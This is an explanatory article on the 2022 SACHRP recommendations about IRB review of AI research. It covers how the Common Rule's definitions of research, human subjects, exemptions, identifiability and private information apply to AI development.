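# The 2022 SACHRP recommendations on IRB review of research involving artificial intelligence

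## The advisory committee, the document and the rules it interprets

Federally funded research on people in the United States often needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants ethically. In October 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts that advised the Secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), approved a document on how the rules for that review apply to research that uses or builds artificial intelligence. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) consists of a short introduction, answers to ten questions about the federal rules, and recommendations to the Secretary.

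The committee's central finding was that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose information it uses. The rules excuse certain low-risk studies from review. According to the committee, regulators wrote these exemptions before large-scale data collection and AI were common, and AI researchers now rely on them for work the drafters did not have in mind. The committee based this finding on the wording of the rules and on how IRBs usually read them, and gave no count of AI studies to support the word "much".

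### Four questions under the Common Rule

The rules are known as the Common Rule because many federal departments and agencies adopted the same text. The HHS version is subpart A of 45 CFR 46 (title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in the Federal Register (2022) that the current version is a final rule of January 19, 2017, and that a later rule delayed its start. People therefore often call it the "2018 Requirements".

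An IRB office that receives a proposal works through four questions in order, because the answer to one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Is it exempt?
4. If it is not exempt, does it meet the criteria for IRB approval?

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that studies its own waiting times is usually not doing research if its aim is to fix its own schedule, but it usually is if its aim is to publish a finding about hospitals in general. Whether training or testing an algorithm counts as research is less obvious, and the committee took a position on it.

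A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains data in one of two ways. The investigator may deal with the person directly, for example by drawing blood or asking questions, and use the resulting information or specimens. Or the investigator may obtain, use, study, analyze or generate "identifiable private information" (or identifiable specimens) without meeting the person. Most AI research on existing datasets can involve human subjects only in the second way. If the records in such a study are not both identifiable and private, the study has no human subjects and the Common Rule imposes no further requirements on it.

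Some studies do have human subjects and are still exempt, which means that most of the rule's requirements do not apply to them. The rule lists the exempt categories, and the important one for AI covers secondary research, meaning research on information that somebody first collected for another purpose, such as medical care. A secondary study can qualify in any of four ways:

- the information is publicly available
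- the investigator records it so that nobody can readily ascertain whose it is, and does not contact the people or try to reidentify them
- the use falls under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law
- a federal agency conducts the study, or has it conducted, with information the government collected for other purposes and protects under federal privacy statutes.

A study reaches the approval criteria in section 46.111 only if it has passed all three of these points. To approve the study, the IRB must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is equitable, that the researchers will protect privacy, and that they will seek informed consent unless the IRB waives it. If the study involves no more than minimal risk and fits a listed category, it can go through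 expedited review, in which one experienced reviewer can approve it without a meeting of the full board.

The protections that most people associate with research ethics thus come at the end of the sequence. SACHRP expected "only a subset" of AI studies to get that far and most of those to qualify for expedited review, so a study can comply with every step and still receive very little scrutiny.

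The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, and to other research where an institution has chosen to extend the same standards. Many universities do this for all their studies, whoever pays. Most commercial AI training falls outside the rule. A company that trains a model on web text with its own money ordinarily has no duties under it, even if the same work at a federally funded laboratory would count as human subjects research. Other law may still apply, such as the FDA's rules for clinical studies of medical devices. The committee asked whether federally funded research should meet a higher standard than commercial activity, and observed that the rule avoids the question by treating much of the information involved as public.

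### The committee and its place in the department

SACHRP was established in 2003 and consisted entirely of volunteers, according to *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025), a note by two lawyers at Holland & Knight. The Federal Register's *Meeting of the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections* (2022) describes the committee's task as giving the Secretary expert advice and recommendations "through the Assistant Secretary for Health". Two standing subcommittees prepared its texts. One worked on how subpart A applies to current research, and the other on where the rules of different HHS agencies could be better aligned.

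The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which is separate from the committee, is the HHS office that interprets and enforces the Common Rule. The two are easy to confuse because they worked closely together. OHRP's director, Jerry Menikoff, was also the committee's executive secretary, an OHRP official ran its daily business, and the committee's documents appear on OHRP's part of the HHS website. But the committee members who approved those documents came from outside OHRP. The members whom HHS lists for the July 2022 meeting worked at universities, a hospital and three drug companies, except for one patient advocate.

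HHS introduces the committee's 2022 recommendations with a notice that they are only advice and not the official position of OHRP or the department. The chair sent each approved text to the Secretary, the Assistant Secretary and the director of OHRP for consideration, but none of them had to act on it. An IRB may find the AI document persuasive but cannot cite it as a requirement, and OHRP cannot penalize an institution for ignoring it.

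Readers often confuse the committee's advice with OHRP's own position. Bourque and Hesse call the committee's work on AI "guidance", which in this field normally means OHRP's own statement of how it reads the rule. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence with the IRB Recommendations from SACHRP* describes the committee correctly in its opening lines but names OHRP as the author in its reference. The ten questions under the heading "Charge to SACHRP" were the committee's own assignment, and the committee answered them itself, though some readers think it wanted OHRP to answer them. The committee's requests are in its recommendations, which go to the Secretary.

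### From the first panel to the October text

The committee took up the subject more than a year before it approved any recommendations on it. SACHRP's agenda for July 21–22, 2021 set aside two hours for a panel of six specialists, among them the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Mary L. Gray of Microsoft Research, and another hour for discussion with the members. A second session followed on October 27. SACHRP's agenda for October 26–27, 2021 lists David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, and Vitaly Shmatikov, a computer scientist at Cornell, as guests. The choice of guests fits the document's later emphasis on identifiability. Narayanan and Shmatikov are known for showing in 2008 that a little outside knowledge was enough to identify individual subscribers in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings.

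Stephen Rosenfeld, a physician on the harmonization subcommittee, presented the topic from March 2022 onward. SACHRP scheduled an hour and a quarter for it at the March 10–11 meeting. The chair, Douglas Diekema, reported the results of that meeting in a letter that contains no AI text but includes *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, on people who are affected by research but do not meet the definition of a human subject. The committee later incorporated those recommendations into the AI document by reference, along with its 2021 recommendations on justice, a topic Rosenfeld had also presented.

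By July 2022 the committee had a much longer draft, which it called a framework. The comments that the World Privacy Forum (2022), a nonprofit research group, sent on July 20 show the draft's outline. It had at least 528 numbered lines. It first defined AI, then covered "big data", software as a medical device, potential harms and the parts of the Common Rule that caused concern, and then made its recommendations. The Forum supported much of the draft but objected to the definition of AI, and urged the committee to adopt the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had negotiated among its member countries.

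The next day, the committee approved a far shorter text, which HHS published as *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*. It opens by acknowledging that the members "did not reach consensus on a concise background framing". They answered the ten questions anyway because the technology was spreading quickly and they did not want to delay. The committee cut the draft's opening sections but kept the three topics that the Forum had discussed under the draft's recommendations: identifiability and privacy, the definition of a human subject, and the inclusion of affected groups. Diekema sent the text to Secretary Xavier Becerra on July 25, as the last of five attachments.

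Three months later, the committee returned to the July recommendations. The official notice of the October meeting listed a "review and potential amendment" of them, and Rosenfeld had an hour on SACHRP's agenda for October 19–20, 2022, in a meeting that dealt mostly with two proposed FDA rules. HHS records the approval as October 19, but the agenda, which HHS last reviewed on October 7, has the item on October 20. The committee may have rearranged its schedule, or HHS may have used the first day of the meeting. The discrepancy matters little, because the letter to the Secretary is dated October 21.

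The October revision was partial:

| Part | July text | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A paragraph on the failure to agree on a framing | Two paragraphs on AI as a set of methods that need few assumptions and a great deal of data, and on concern about harm to individuals and groups |
| Answer 1, on what counts as research | A short answer on data that somebody collected for another purpose | A longer version of that answer, with a new position on validating algorithms |
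| Answer 2, on who is a human subject | A brief statement that people whose identifiable private information is involved are human subjects | A discussion of when information is "about" a person |
| Answer 3, on exemptions | "See question 1" | A full answer |
| Answer 5, on useful tools | Five references | The same five and two more |

The new references are to the White House *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and a Federal Trade Commission notice on commercial surveillance, both of which appeared after the July meeting. In its October discussion of validation, the committee compared an AI tool to an in vitro diagnostic device, meaning a test that a laboratory runs on a sample such as blood. The Forum's comments show that the earlier long draft had made the same comparison, which the July text left out.

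Everything else is nearly identical, including all the recommendations, with changes as small as "is separate from" in place of "occurs separately from". A reader who wants to know what the committee asked the Secretary to do can use either text. But the two texts differ in their answers on when AI work counts as research and when it is exempt, which are the answers an IRB office is most likely to look up. The Teachers College page still cites the July text, which has only three words on exemptions. The page also reprints the ten questions, with the college's own instructions to researchers in place of the committee's answers.

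### The ten questions

The questions overlap, and it is easier to take them in groups than in their original order.

- **Whether the rule applies (questions 1, 2, 3 and 7).** When is collecting data for AI research, when are the people in the data human subjects, when is the work exempt, and does AI raise any new issue about applicability?
- **What an IRB should look at (questions 4, 6 and 8).** Which protections matter most for people in the datasets, what should a consent form disclose, and which approval criteria need special attention? Question 4 also asks about people who are not human subjects.
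- **What lies around the review (questions 5, 9 and 10).** Which existing tools can help, what should institutions do beyond the work of their IRBs, and how should IRBs think about bias?

The answers are uneven, and the committee answered question 8 in a single sentence that refers back to questions 4 and 6. On question 7, it wrote that IRBs have little "wiggle room" in deciding whether the rule applies, and suggested that a better question is whether the current definitions allow an IRB to protect both individuals and groups adequately. That reply helps explain why a document with "IRB considerations" in its title contains so few instructions for IRBs. The committee thought the main difficulties lay in the regulations, where an IRB can do little and the Secretary can do more.

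### The document's standing today

HHS states that the committee's termination took effect on March 31, 2025. Bourque and Hesse report that HHS had already canceled the meeting planned for March 19. The latest recommendation on SACHRP's list went to the Secretary in October 2024 and concerns uninformative research, not AI.

The AI document is still on the HHS website, and it never had legal force. In 2022 the committee needed only three months to notice that its answers were too thin and replace them. The practical loss is that no one can now revise the October text in the committee's name or ask a new Secretary what became of the recommendations.

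OHRP remains responsible for the rule and has taken up AI itself. On September 19, 2024, it held a public workshop on the ethics and governance of AI in human research, which Azar (2024) describes in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI*. A workshop does not settle how the regulations apply, however, and the office's capacity to do more is uncertain. HHS made broad staff cuts in the spring of 2025, and Bourque and Hesse wrote that April that the overall effect on OHRP was unclear.

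Former members of SACHRP have since founded an independent committee, NACHRP. It can publish advice on the same subjects, but it lacks the old committee's formal charge to advise the Secretary.

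## When AI development counts as human subjects research

An AI project needs no IRB review if it is not research, has no human subjects or is exempt. In its October text, the committee was firm about what counts as research but much less clear about who counts as a human subject. It also accepted that much of the work could be exempt anyway.

### Generalizable knowledge

Building an algorithm is a systematic investigation, so whether it counts as research depends on whether its purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. Developers train an algorithm by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of examples, and they validate it by checking it on examples not used in training. Some people argue that collecting data only for training and validation is not research, because it produces a working tool rather than generalizable knowledge.

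SACHRP called this argument "sound" for an algorithm that its makers will apply only to the original dataset. If they want to use it on a broader community or on data not yet collected, the committee considered the work equivalent to developing a diagnostic tool. The makers of a new blood test must try it on samples from some people before offering it to everyone, and those people are taking part in research. The committee saw no difference in this respect between an AI tool and an in vitro diagnostic device, and concluded that both should have "the same degree of regulatory oversight".

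The analogy answers the argument well. The makers of a blood test also want a product, yet few would deny that measuring its error rate is research. Likewise, a finding that an algorithm detects most cases of a disease in a certain kind of patient is a general claim. The rule's definition of research also expressly includes "research development, testing, and evaluation". Those words are probably the best support for the committee's position, although the committee did not cite them.

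But the committee's concession covers very little, because people build predictive algorithms to use on new cases and hardly any tool stays with its original dataset. Under the committee's wording, building a tool for data "not-yet-collected" is enough to make the work research, even if a hospital builds it solely for its own future patients. IRB offices often treat such local projects as quality improvement, which is outside the rule. The committee did not mention quality improvement, and intending to use a tool on other people is not quite the same as intending to produce knowledge. An office could reasonably accept the analogy for a tool that the developers will publish or sell but hesitate over one that only the hospital will use.

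The phrase "the same degree of regulatory oversight" is harder to apply. Much of the oversight of diagnostic devices comes from the FDA, whose rules differ from the Common Rule. Under the FDA's device regulations, a person can be a research subject merely because investigators use an experimental test on that person's specimen, even if they do not know whose it is. The FDA also has no general exemption for secondary research. Taken literally, the analogy would give people in an anonymous dataset more protection than the Common Rule does. The committee cannot have meant that, since it later said that much AI research is exempt. The comparison is best read as addressing only whether AI development is research.

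The Common Rule and the FDA's human subjects regulations still differ. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the FDA proposed a rule in September 2022 to bring them closer together but had not finalized it. A federally funded study of an AI medical device may therefore have to satisfy both sets of rules.

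### Information "about" a person

The words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject raise a similar dispute. Suppose a researcher copies thousands of portraits from websites to characterize human faces in general, and has no interest in who the people are. One could argue that the images are not about those people, so the study has no human subjects.

The July text that HHS published does not address this argument. The committee pointed out that identifiable private information was already a premise of the question, and answered that the people concerned "should be considered human subjects".

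In October, SACHRP compared the example of the faces with the way laboratories establish normal ranges. To determine what level of potassium is normal, a laboratory measures it in a group of healthy people and reports the range in which most of them fall. These volunteers are human subjects even though the laboratory does not want to know anything about any particular one of them. The words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject apply equally to studies that deal with people directly and to studies that only use their identifiable private information. The researcher's lack of interest in individuals should therefore matter no more when a program copies their photographs than when a nurse draws their blood.

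The committee concluded that the rule's drafters had not intended a separate inquiry into whether information is about someone. It thought requiring one would complicate decisions about exemptions and add an unjustified burden. In its view, AI newly makes it possible to use identifiable private information without any contact with the person. This is somewhat overstated, since researchers were reading medical charts without meeting the patients long before AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from direct contact toward the analysis of health data that was already under way between 1991 and 2017. AI has mainly increased the number of people whose information one study can use.

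The July answer said that the people in the portraits are human subjects, but the committee removed that sentence in October and did not replace it. The October answer is still much more likely to mean that they are human subjects than that they are not, although a hasty reader could conclude otherwise because an IRB need not ask whether the portraits are about anyone. The comparison with normal ranges supports the first reading, and so does the committee's concern for exemption decisions, because an office considers an exemption only after it has found human subjects.

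This reading also has an awkward consequence. A patient's chart may name his daughter as his emergency contact. If it does not matter whom the information is about, the daughter seems to become a human subject in a study of her father's illness. The committee did not discuss such incidental mentions. It also did not decide the case of the faces, which may depend instead on whether a portrait on an open website is private information.

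### The exemption for secondary research

The exemption for secondary research is in section 46.104(d)(4), and each of its four conditions fits a different kind of AI project.

| Paragraph | Condition | AI project that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | The information is publicly available | Training a face classifier on photographs from open websites |
| (ii) | The investigator records the information so that nobody can readily ascertain whose it is, does not contact the people and does not reidentify them | Copying laboratory results from charts without names or record numbers |
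| (iii) | HIPAA regulates the investigator's use of health information for research, health care operations or public health | Training a model on identifiable records inside a hospital |
| (iv) | A federal agency conducts the research, or has it conducted, with information the government obtained for nonresearch purposes and keeps under federal privacy statutes | Predicting the outcome of benefit claims from an agency's own files |

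The committee thought that paragraphs (i) and (ii) could be read to cover much AI research. This is because developers tend to take text and images from the web, or reuse records that others made for another purpose, and they rarely need people's names to train a model.

The 2017 revision of the rule also made the exemption easier to use. Teachers College's *CommonRule Updates*, a summary for the college's researchers, notes that the exemption is "no longer limited to retrospective data review". A team can now plan a study around records that a hospital has not yet created, which is useful for developers who retrain a model every year. The college requires someone other than the researchers to check that a study is exempt.

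Paragraph (iii) exists to avoid regulating the same study twice, according to the Congressional Research Service. HIPAA generally requires the patient's authorization before anyone uses identifiable health information for research, unless an IRB or a privacy board waives it. A study exempt under this paragraph may therefore still come before a board. The board decides whether the researchers may use the records without asking the patients, but it does not have to apply the Common Rule's approval criteria.

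The committee's complaint that regulators did not write the exemptions with AI in mind is fair for paragraphs (i) and (ii), whose substance comes from the older rule. It is less convincing for paragraph (iii), which dates from 2017, when research on large health databases was already growing quickly and was part of the background to the revision. The committee did not press this complaint far. It described exemptions as a compromise between the common good of new knowledge and people's control over their own participation, and wrote that the present approach is "not necessarily wrong".

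The committee's better argument, which does not depend on what the drafters foresaw, is that an exemption for secondary research wrongly treats the original collection as having settled whether researchers could use the data. People who post on social media might have held back if they had known how researchers would use their posts. Patients have even less choice, because they cannot get medical care without someone making a record of it.

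The committee also blurred the distinction between exempt research and research that involves no human subjects, which IRB offices have to make every day. It discussed "de-identified" medical records as an example of exempt research. Paragraph (ii), however, applies when an investigator has access to identifiable information and leaves the identifiers out of the research file. If the identifiers are removed before the investigator receives the records, and the investigator cannot readily work out whose they are, the study ordinarily has no human subjects and needs no exemption. The committee knew this, since it wrote elsewhere that much AI research would not be considered to involve human subjects.

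A researcher who relies on paragraph (ii) must not contact or reidentify anyone. The Common Rule puts no such condition on a researcher who receives data without identifiers, although a contract with the supplier may. If that researcher reidentifies people, the study becomes human subjects research because it has generated identifiable private information, but by then the harm may already have occurred.

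### Five versions of a sepsis predictor

Suppose a federally funded team at a hospital wants to build a model that warns doctors which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because the team intends other hospitals to use the model, the committee would consider the work research. Whether it needs IRB review depends on how the team gets its data.

**(a) Records received without identifiers.** The hospital's data office removes names and record numbers before the team sees the records, and the team cannot recover them. The study has no human subjects, so the Common Rule does not apply. HIPAA still governs what the data office may release. Its standard list of identifiers includes admission dates, so the office might replace each date with the number of hours since the patient arrived, which is the information a sepsis model needs.

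**(b) Identifiable records copied without identifiers.** A member of the team opens the charts, sees the names and copies only the temperatures, blood pressures and test results. The patients are human subjects because an investigator has obtained identifiable private information about them. The study is exempt under paragraph (ii), provided the team keeps no list linking the rows of its file to the charts. The file may be identical to the one in version (a), and the patients' legal status differs only because a researcher, rather than the data office, left out the names.

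**(c) Identifiable records under HIPAA.** The team keeps the record numbers to add later test results. It can no longer use paragraph (ii), but paragraph (iii) exempts the study as long as HIPAA regulates the team's use of the records. The team needs the patients' authorization or a waiver.

**(d) New data from wearables.** The team gives patients a wristband that measures their pulse and temperature. The exemption for secondary research is not available because the team is now collecting data directly from patients for the study. An IRB has to review the study, and the committee expected participants in this kind of work to be protected by voluntary and informed consent. The result could be different if the team obtained old readings from watches that people had bought for themselves, because that would be secondary research. However, HIPAA often does not apply to the company that sells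 the watch.

**(e) A tool used only on the original dataset.** The hospital runs the algorithm once over last year's admissions to find sepsis cases that its staff failed to record, then discards the algorithm. Under the committee's concession, this is not research, so the later questions don't arise. The algorithm is also no longer a predictor in any useful sense, because the patients have already recovered or died. If the hospital starts running it on new patients, the concession no longer applies.

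Only the version with the wristbands clearly requires IRB review under the Common Rule. It is also the only version in which patients would know about the study without anyone telling them.

### What remains for review

Some secondary studies meet none of the four conditions. For example, the hospital might send private, identifiable records to a university computer science laboratory that HIPAA does not cover, and the laboratory might keep the names to match them with death certificates. An IRB must review this study, but the committee expected the review to be light.

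The committee thought the IRB would probably find that the study involves no more than minimal risk, because the collection and use of data "has become a ubiquitous reality of everyday life". This is a plausible prediction of how IRBs behave, but it is troubling as a standard because the more data companies collect about people, the less risky research on those people will appear. Under the rule, risk is minimal when the probability and size of the *harm* are no greater than those encountered in daily life, and a common practice can still be harmful.

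A minimal-risk study of this kind fits category 5 on the federal list for expedited review, which covers research on materials that others collected for nonresearch purposes. A single reviewer may approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board may reject it. Under the 2018 Requirements, the IRB does not have to review the study each year unless it gives a reason for doing so, even if the developers keep changing the model.

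The committee thought that fair selection of subjects and protection of their privacy would be the most important of the remaining approval criteria. It saw no clear difference under either criterion between data for developing a model and data for testing one. It expected weighing risks and benefits to add little to the review, partly because of how IRBs treat the long-range effects of research.

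Nor would the researchers usually have to ask for consent. An IRB may waive it if all of these conditions hold:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
- they could not practicably carry it out without using the information in identifiable form
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare
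- the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The committee considered a waiver "very likely" and gave only the impracticability of obtaining consent as the reason. That is easy to show for a study of several hundred thousand former patients, many of whom have moved or died. It is harder to show that the research could not practicably be done without identifiable information, which a waiver also requires. The computer science laboratory could meet this requirement because it needs names to find the death certificates, but most teams that train a model could do without them. An IRB that took the requirement seriously would tell such a team to remove the names. The study would then probably qualify for an exemption, and the IRB would no longer oversee it.

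### Plans to change the rule

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service asked whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable private information is used in secondary research to develop AI. It suggested that policymakers might also evaluate whether the rule "should apply to this type of research". It listed this as an issue for Congress to consider and took no position.

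HHS's own plans point toward less review. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule among its deregulatory actions. The examples include "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities" and more flexibility in reviewing very small changes to a study. The statement does not identify the low-risk activities or connect them with AI. But secondary research on data is an obvious candidate for exemption if IRBs regard it as minimal risk, as the committee expected.

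The planned revision is number 0937-AA16 in the federal regulatory agenda, the government's list of rules that agencies expect to work on in the next twelve months. LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) dates the agenda's online release to July 3. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), a list by an association of public universities, gives the entry's title as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight". It lists the revision at the proposed rule stage, which means that HHS intends to publish a draft for comment.

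*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a blog post strongly opposed to the plan, quotes HHS as arguing that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". The committee said something very similar in 2022, but it concluded that the rule protected people too little, whereas HHS now emphasizes the burden on investigators and institutions.

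HHS had not published a proposed rule when Gill wrote on September 20, 2026. A significant rule normally goes through White House review before publication, but this one (0937-AA16) is not in *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), the government's list of pending reviews, whose latest entries date from October 21. HHS had therefore probably not yet sent the draft to the White House. Until HHS publishes a proposed rule, nobody outside the government can tell whether the new exemptions would cover AI research that IRBs still review. The other departments that share the Common Rule would also have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

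## Identifiability and the line between public and private data

Much AI research on existing records needs no IRB review because the records do not count as identifiable or do not count as private. The committee thought technology had undermined both tests, and three of its requests to the Secretary concern them.

### What "readily ascertained" means

Under the Common Rule, private information is identifiable if the investigator knows or "may readily" ascertain whose it is. The rule does not define "readily". HHS's *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018) explains how OHRP applies the test to coded data. Suppose a tissue bank replaces each donor's name with a number and keeps the key that links the two. A researcher who receives only the coded records is not doing human subjects research if, for example, the bank agrees not to release the key while the donors are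 alive. But if the bank's staff also help analyze the data or coauthor the paper, OHRP regards the work as human subjects research, because someone on the research team can then look up the names.

Identifiability depends on what a particular team can easily find out at the time, not on what a stranger could do with a leaked copy of the file or what better software may make possible in five years. OHRP recommends that institutions not let investigators decide for themselves that their coded data involve no human subjects.

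SACHRP thought this approach was appropriate "when data were analyzed in isolation". It was referring to a time when researchers collected most data within well-defined studies, before electronic health records were widespread and genome sequencing was routine. A list of blood pressures without names was anonymous in practice if nobody had other data to compare it with. The committee called genomic data "arguably intrinsically identifying". However, the Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that a genome sequence without a name or address is still not considered readily identifiable.

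The committee's complaint covers several problems that need different remedies. Someone may combine datasets to identify the person behind a record. A model may infer facts that a person never disclosed. A record may also be so detailed that studying it is much like studying the person, even if nobody learns the person's name.

### Linking datasets

Suppose a hospital releases a file without names that gives each patient's sex, date of birth and postal area. Suppose also that one of these areas has 20,000 residents under the age of 80. There are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date. If births are spread evenly, the probability that none of the other 19,999 residents shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about e^(−0.34), which is 71%. About 14,200 residents therefore have a combination that no one else in the area shares.

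Real births are less even, which lowers the figure somewhat. The amount of detail in the file matters much more:

| Details in the file, besides the postal area | Possible combinations | Residents who are unique |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and year of birth | 160 | Practically none |
| Sex, month and year of birth | 1,920 | Practically none |
| Sex and full date of birth | 58,400 | 71% |
| Sex, full date of birth and which of ten equally busy clinics the person uses | 584,000 | 97% |

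Even a unique record doesn't include the patient's name, so someone trying to identify the patient must find the same combination of attributes in a second source that has names, such as a voter list. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts this way in the 1990s. In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye used a statistical model of how distinctive people are to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to reidentify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. Whether an investigator could *readily* identify people also depends on which datasets with names she can get.

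AI probably makes the most difference in searching for a match. Sweeney could compare columns of dates and postal codes, but a language model can also read free text, such as a doctor's notes, pick out an unusual job or a rare operation, and look for the same details elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service reports that commentators think AI is making reidentification easier, but it gives no measurements.

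If matching takes less effort, more data become identifiable even if the rule's wording stays the same. A large professional association made this point in favor of the existing definition before the 2017 revision, according to the agencies' summary of comments in the Federal Register (2017). The association noted that what was "readily ascertainable" had changed over the previous ten years and would change again. An IRB can therefore already take new technology into account, but it has to know what the technology can do. Several other commenters asked the government for guidance on the phrase "readily ascertainable."

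The committee was more concerned that people could be identified in the future. Researchers who collect data without names make an "implicit promise" that nobody will later connect the data with the people it describes, and the committee thought this promise had become very hard to keep. It mentioned technologies that could strengthen the promise and referred readers to *The Ethical Algorithm*, a 2020 book by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth.

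One of the main techniques in that book is differential privacy. In a common arrangement, researchers send questions to a system that adds random noise to each answer, and they never see the records themselves. The noise makes any answer almost equally likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. More exactly, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

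This protection makes the data less useful. With the standard method for a simple count, the average error is 1/ε, or about 10 when ε = 0.1. An error of that size hardly matters if the hospital has 12,000 patients with diabetes, but it makes a count of 12 patients with a rare disease worthless. Every further question weakens the guarantee unless the system adds more noise, which is a problem for developers who pass over the same data thousands of times to train a model. The committee considered such technologies complex and poorly understood, and doubted that researchers would use them unless a regulatory interpretation required it.

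### Inference and "virtual subjects"

Differential privacy does not stop people from using general patterns to draw conclusions about individuals. Suppose a study finds that patients with a certain combination of prescriptions nearly always have HIV. A pharmacist who sees that combination in a customer's prescriptions can infer that the customer has HIV, even if the study never used the customer's records. The pharmacist already knows the customer's name, so the inference does not require reidentifying any data.

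The committee noted that inferring undisclosed information is, in a sense, one of the goals of AI. The Common Rule may cover some of these inferences, because the 2017 revision extended the definition of a human subject to people about whom an investigator *generates* identifiable private information. A researcher who applies the HIV model to a list of named patients may be generating such information.

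But the rule's description of private information fits predictions badly. It includes behavior that a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, and information that a person has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect nobody to make public, and a prediction is neither. The committee welcomed the word "generates" because combined datasets can identify people, but it did not say whether a prediction about a known person counts as private information. The rule also does not apply to the pharmacist, who is not doing research.

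The committee also asked whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the regulations, even though the work would be "without meaningful difference from research on identifiable data". For example, a file might record one woman's clinic visits, purchases and journeys over ten years under a random number. A researcher could learn about her depression and her debts without wanting to know her name, and neither her employer nor anyone else who knows her would find out. If she has been wronged, it is because a stranger examined her life without her permission.

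The committee left open whether a detailed record is enough to make someone a human subject. The question is serious but hard to turn into a rule. If it were enough, a great deal of research on anonymous medical records would need review.

Federal agencies considered a similar step before the 2017 revision. They proposed to treat research on all biospecimens, such as leftover blood and tissue, as human subjects research even if nobody could tell whose they were, and argued that most people wanted a say in the matter. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and the agencies dropped it. The agencies added that any future proposal to promote autonomy should explicitly quantify the harm it might do to research. The committee's 2022 document does not estimate that harm.

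### The case for keeping the present test

SACHRP had once defended the Common Rule's test. HIPAA's standard method of de-identification requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, and in 2004 the committee wanted HIPAA to move closer to the Common Rule's looser standard. In *Appendix B* to a letter on HIPAA, it wrote that there had been "few, if any, reported abuses" under the Common Rule's standard. It thought HIPAA's extra requirements had added significant costs and little if any protection.

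This is some evidence that the test worked for the data of its time, but not strong evidence, because people seldom learn that somebody has recognized them in a research file and so seldom report it. Also, much of the data collection that worried the committee in 2022 did not exist in 2004.

The agencies were not persuaded of a problem in 2017 either, writing in the Federal Register that the public comments "do not identify a specific problem" with the existing interpretation. They wrote that it would be wrong, without good reason, to extend the rule to activities that usually involve very little risk. They also noted that a federally funded investigator who reidentifies biospecimens without IRB approval already violates the rule.

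Many commenters preferred punishing reidentification to requiring consent. SACHRP's own comments at the time asked for strict legal consequences for reidentifying data that others had shared for research, along with more openness and a right to opt out. Penalties would not burden honest researchers, but to be of much use they would have to apply to everyone, including people with no federal funding. They would also be difficult to enforce against someone who matches two files on a laptop and tells nobody.

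The 2022 document gives no count of people harmed by reidentification. The committee based its argument on what has become possible, which is a good reason to reexamine the identifiability test but a weaker reason to replace it.

### Public information

Information that is not private falls outside the definition, even if it easily identifies someone. The definition depends on what a person can reasonably expect, so the committee doubted that it still works on the internet. Social media companies promise to build communities, but their commercial purpose is to collect data and profile groups. Payment cards are convenient but record what people buy. People must now share traditionally private information "as the cost of participation", and those who refuse may face serious social or financial disadvantage. Disclosure is therefore poor evidence that a person was content for anyone to use the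 information.

This argument is strongest for social media. A woman may write about her miscarriage for forty friends on an account that is open to everyone by default. A researcher who copies the post would probably treat it as public.

The website portraits the committee discussed under the "about whom" question are a similar case. A person who puts her photograph on an open website can hardly expect nobody to see it, so an IRB would probably decide it is not private. If the IRB decided otherwise, the study would probably still be exempt because the photograph is publicly available. Neither answer is satisfying if a friend took the photograph at a party and posted it without asking her.

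Card payments are a less suitable example. A customer gives her bank and the shop information for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect them not to publish it, so her purchases seem to be private under the existing definition. Researchers who buy such data can avoid review if the seller has removed the names. This is a problem of identifiability, which a new definition of "public" would not solve.

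Defining private information by people's expectations has the same drawback as the minimal risk standard. Both protect people less as companies record more about them. But a much broader definition would also do harm. It could require a political scientist to get an ethics board's approval to study what senators post online, which few people think should be necessary.

### Three requests and an overdue duty

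The committee asked the Secretary to:

- carry out the regular reexamination of identifiability that the Common Rule already requires
- consider whether participants and the general public would still find identifiability useful for setting limits on federal protections
- consider a "more nuanced but explicit definition" of public and private behavior and of private information.

The committee did not propose wording for the new definition. It will be hard to write one that is explicit enough for two IRBs to reach the same answer about the same post and nuanced enough to account for who wrote it and for whom. In 2017, the agencies considered a much smaller change, adding the words "shared or" to the definition of private information, but decided against it because it would have had no effect.

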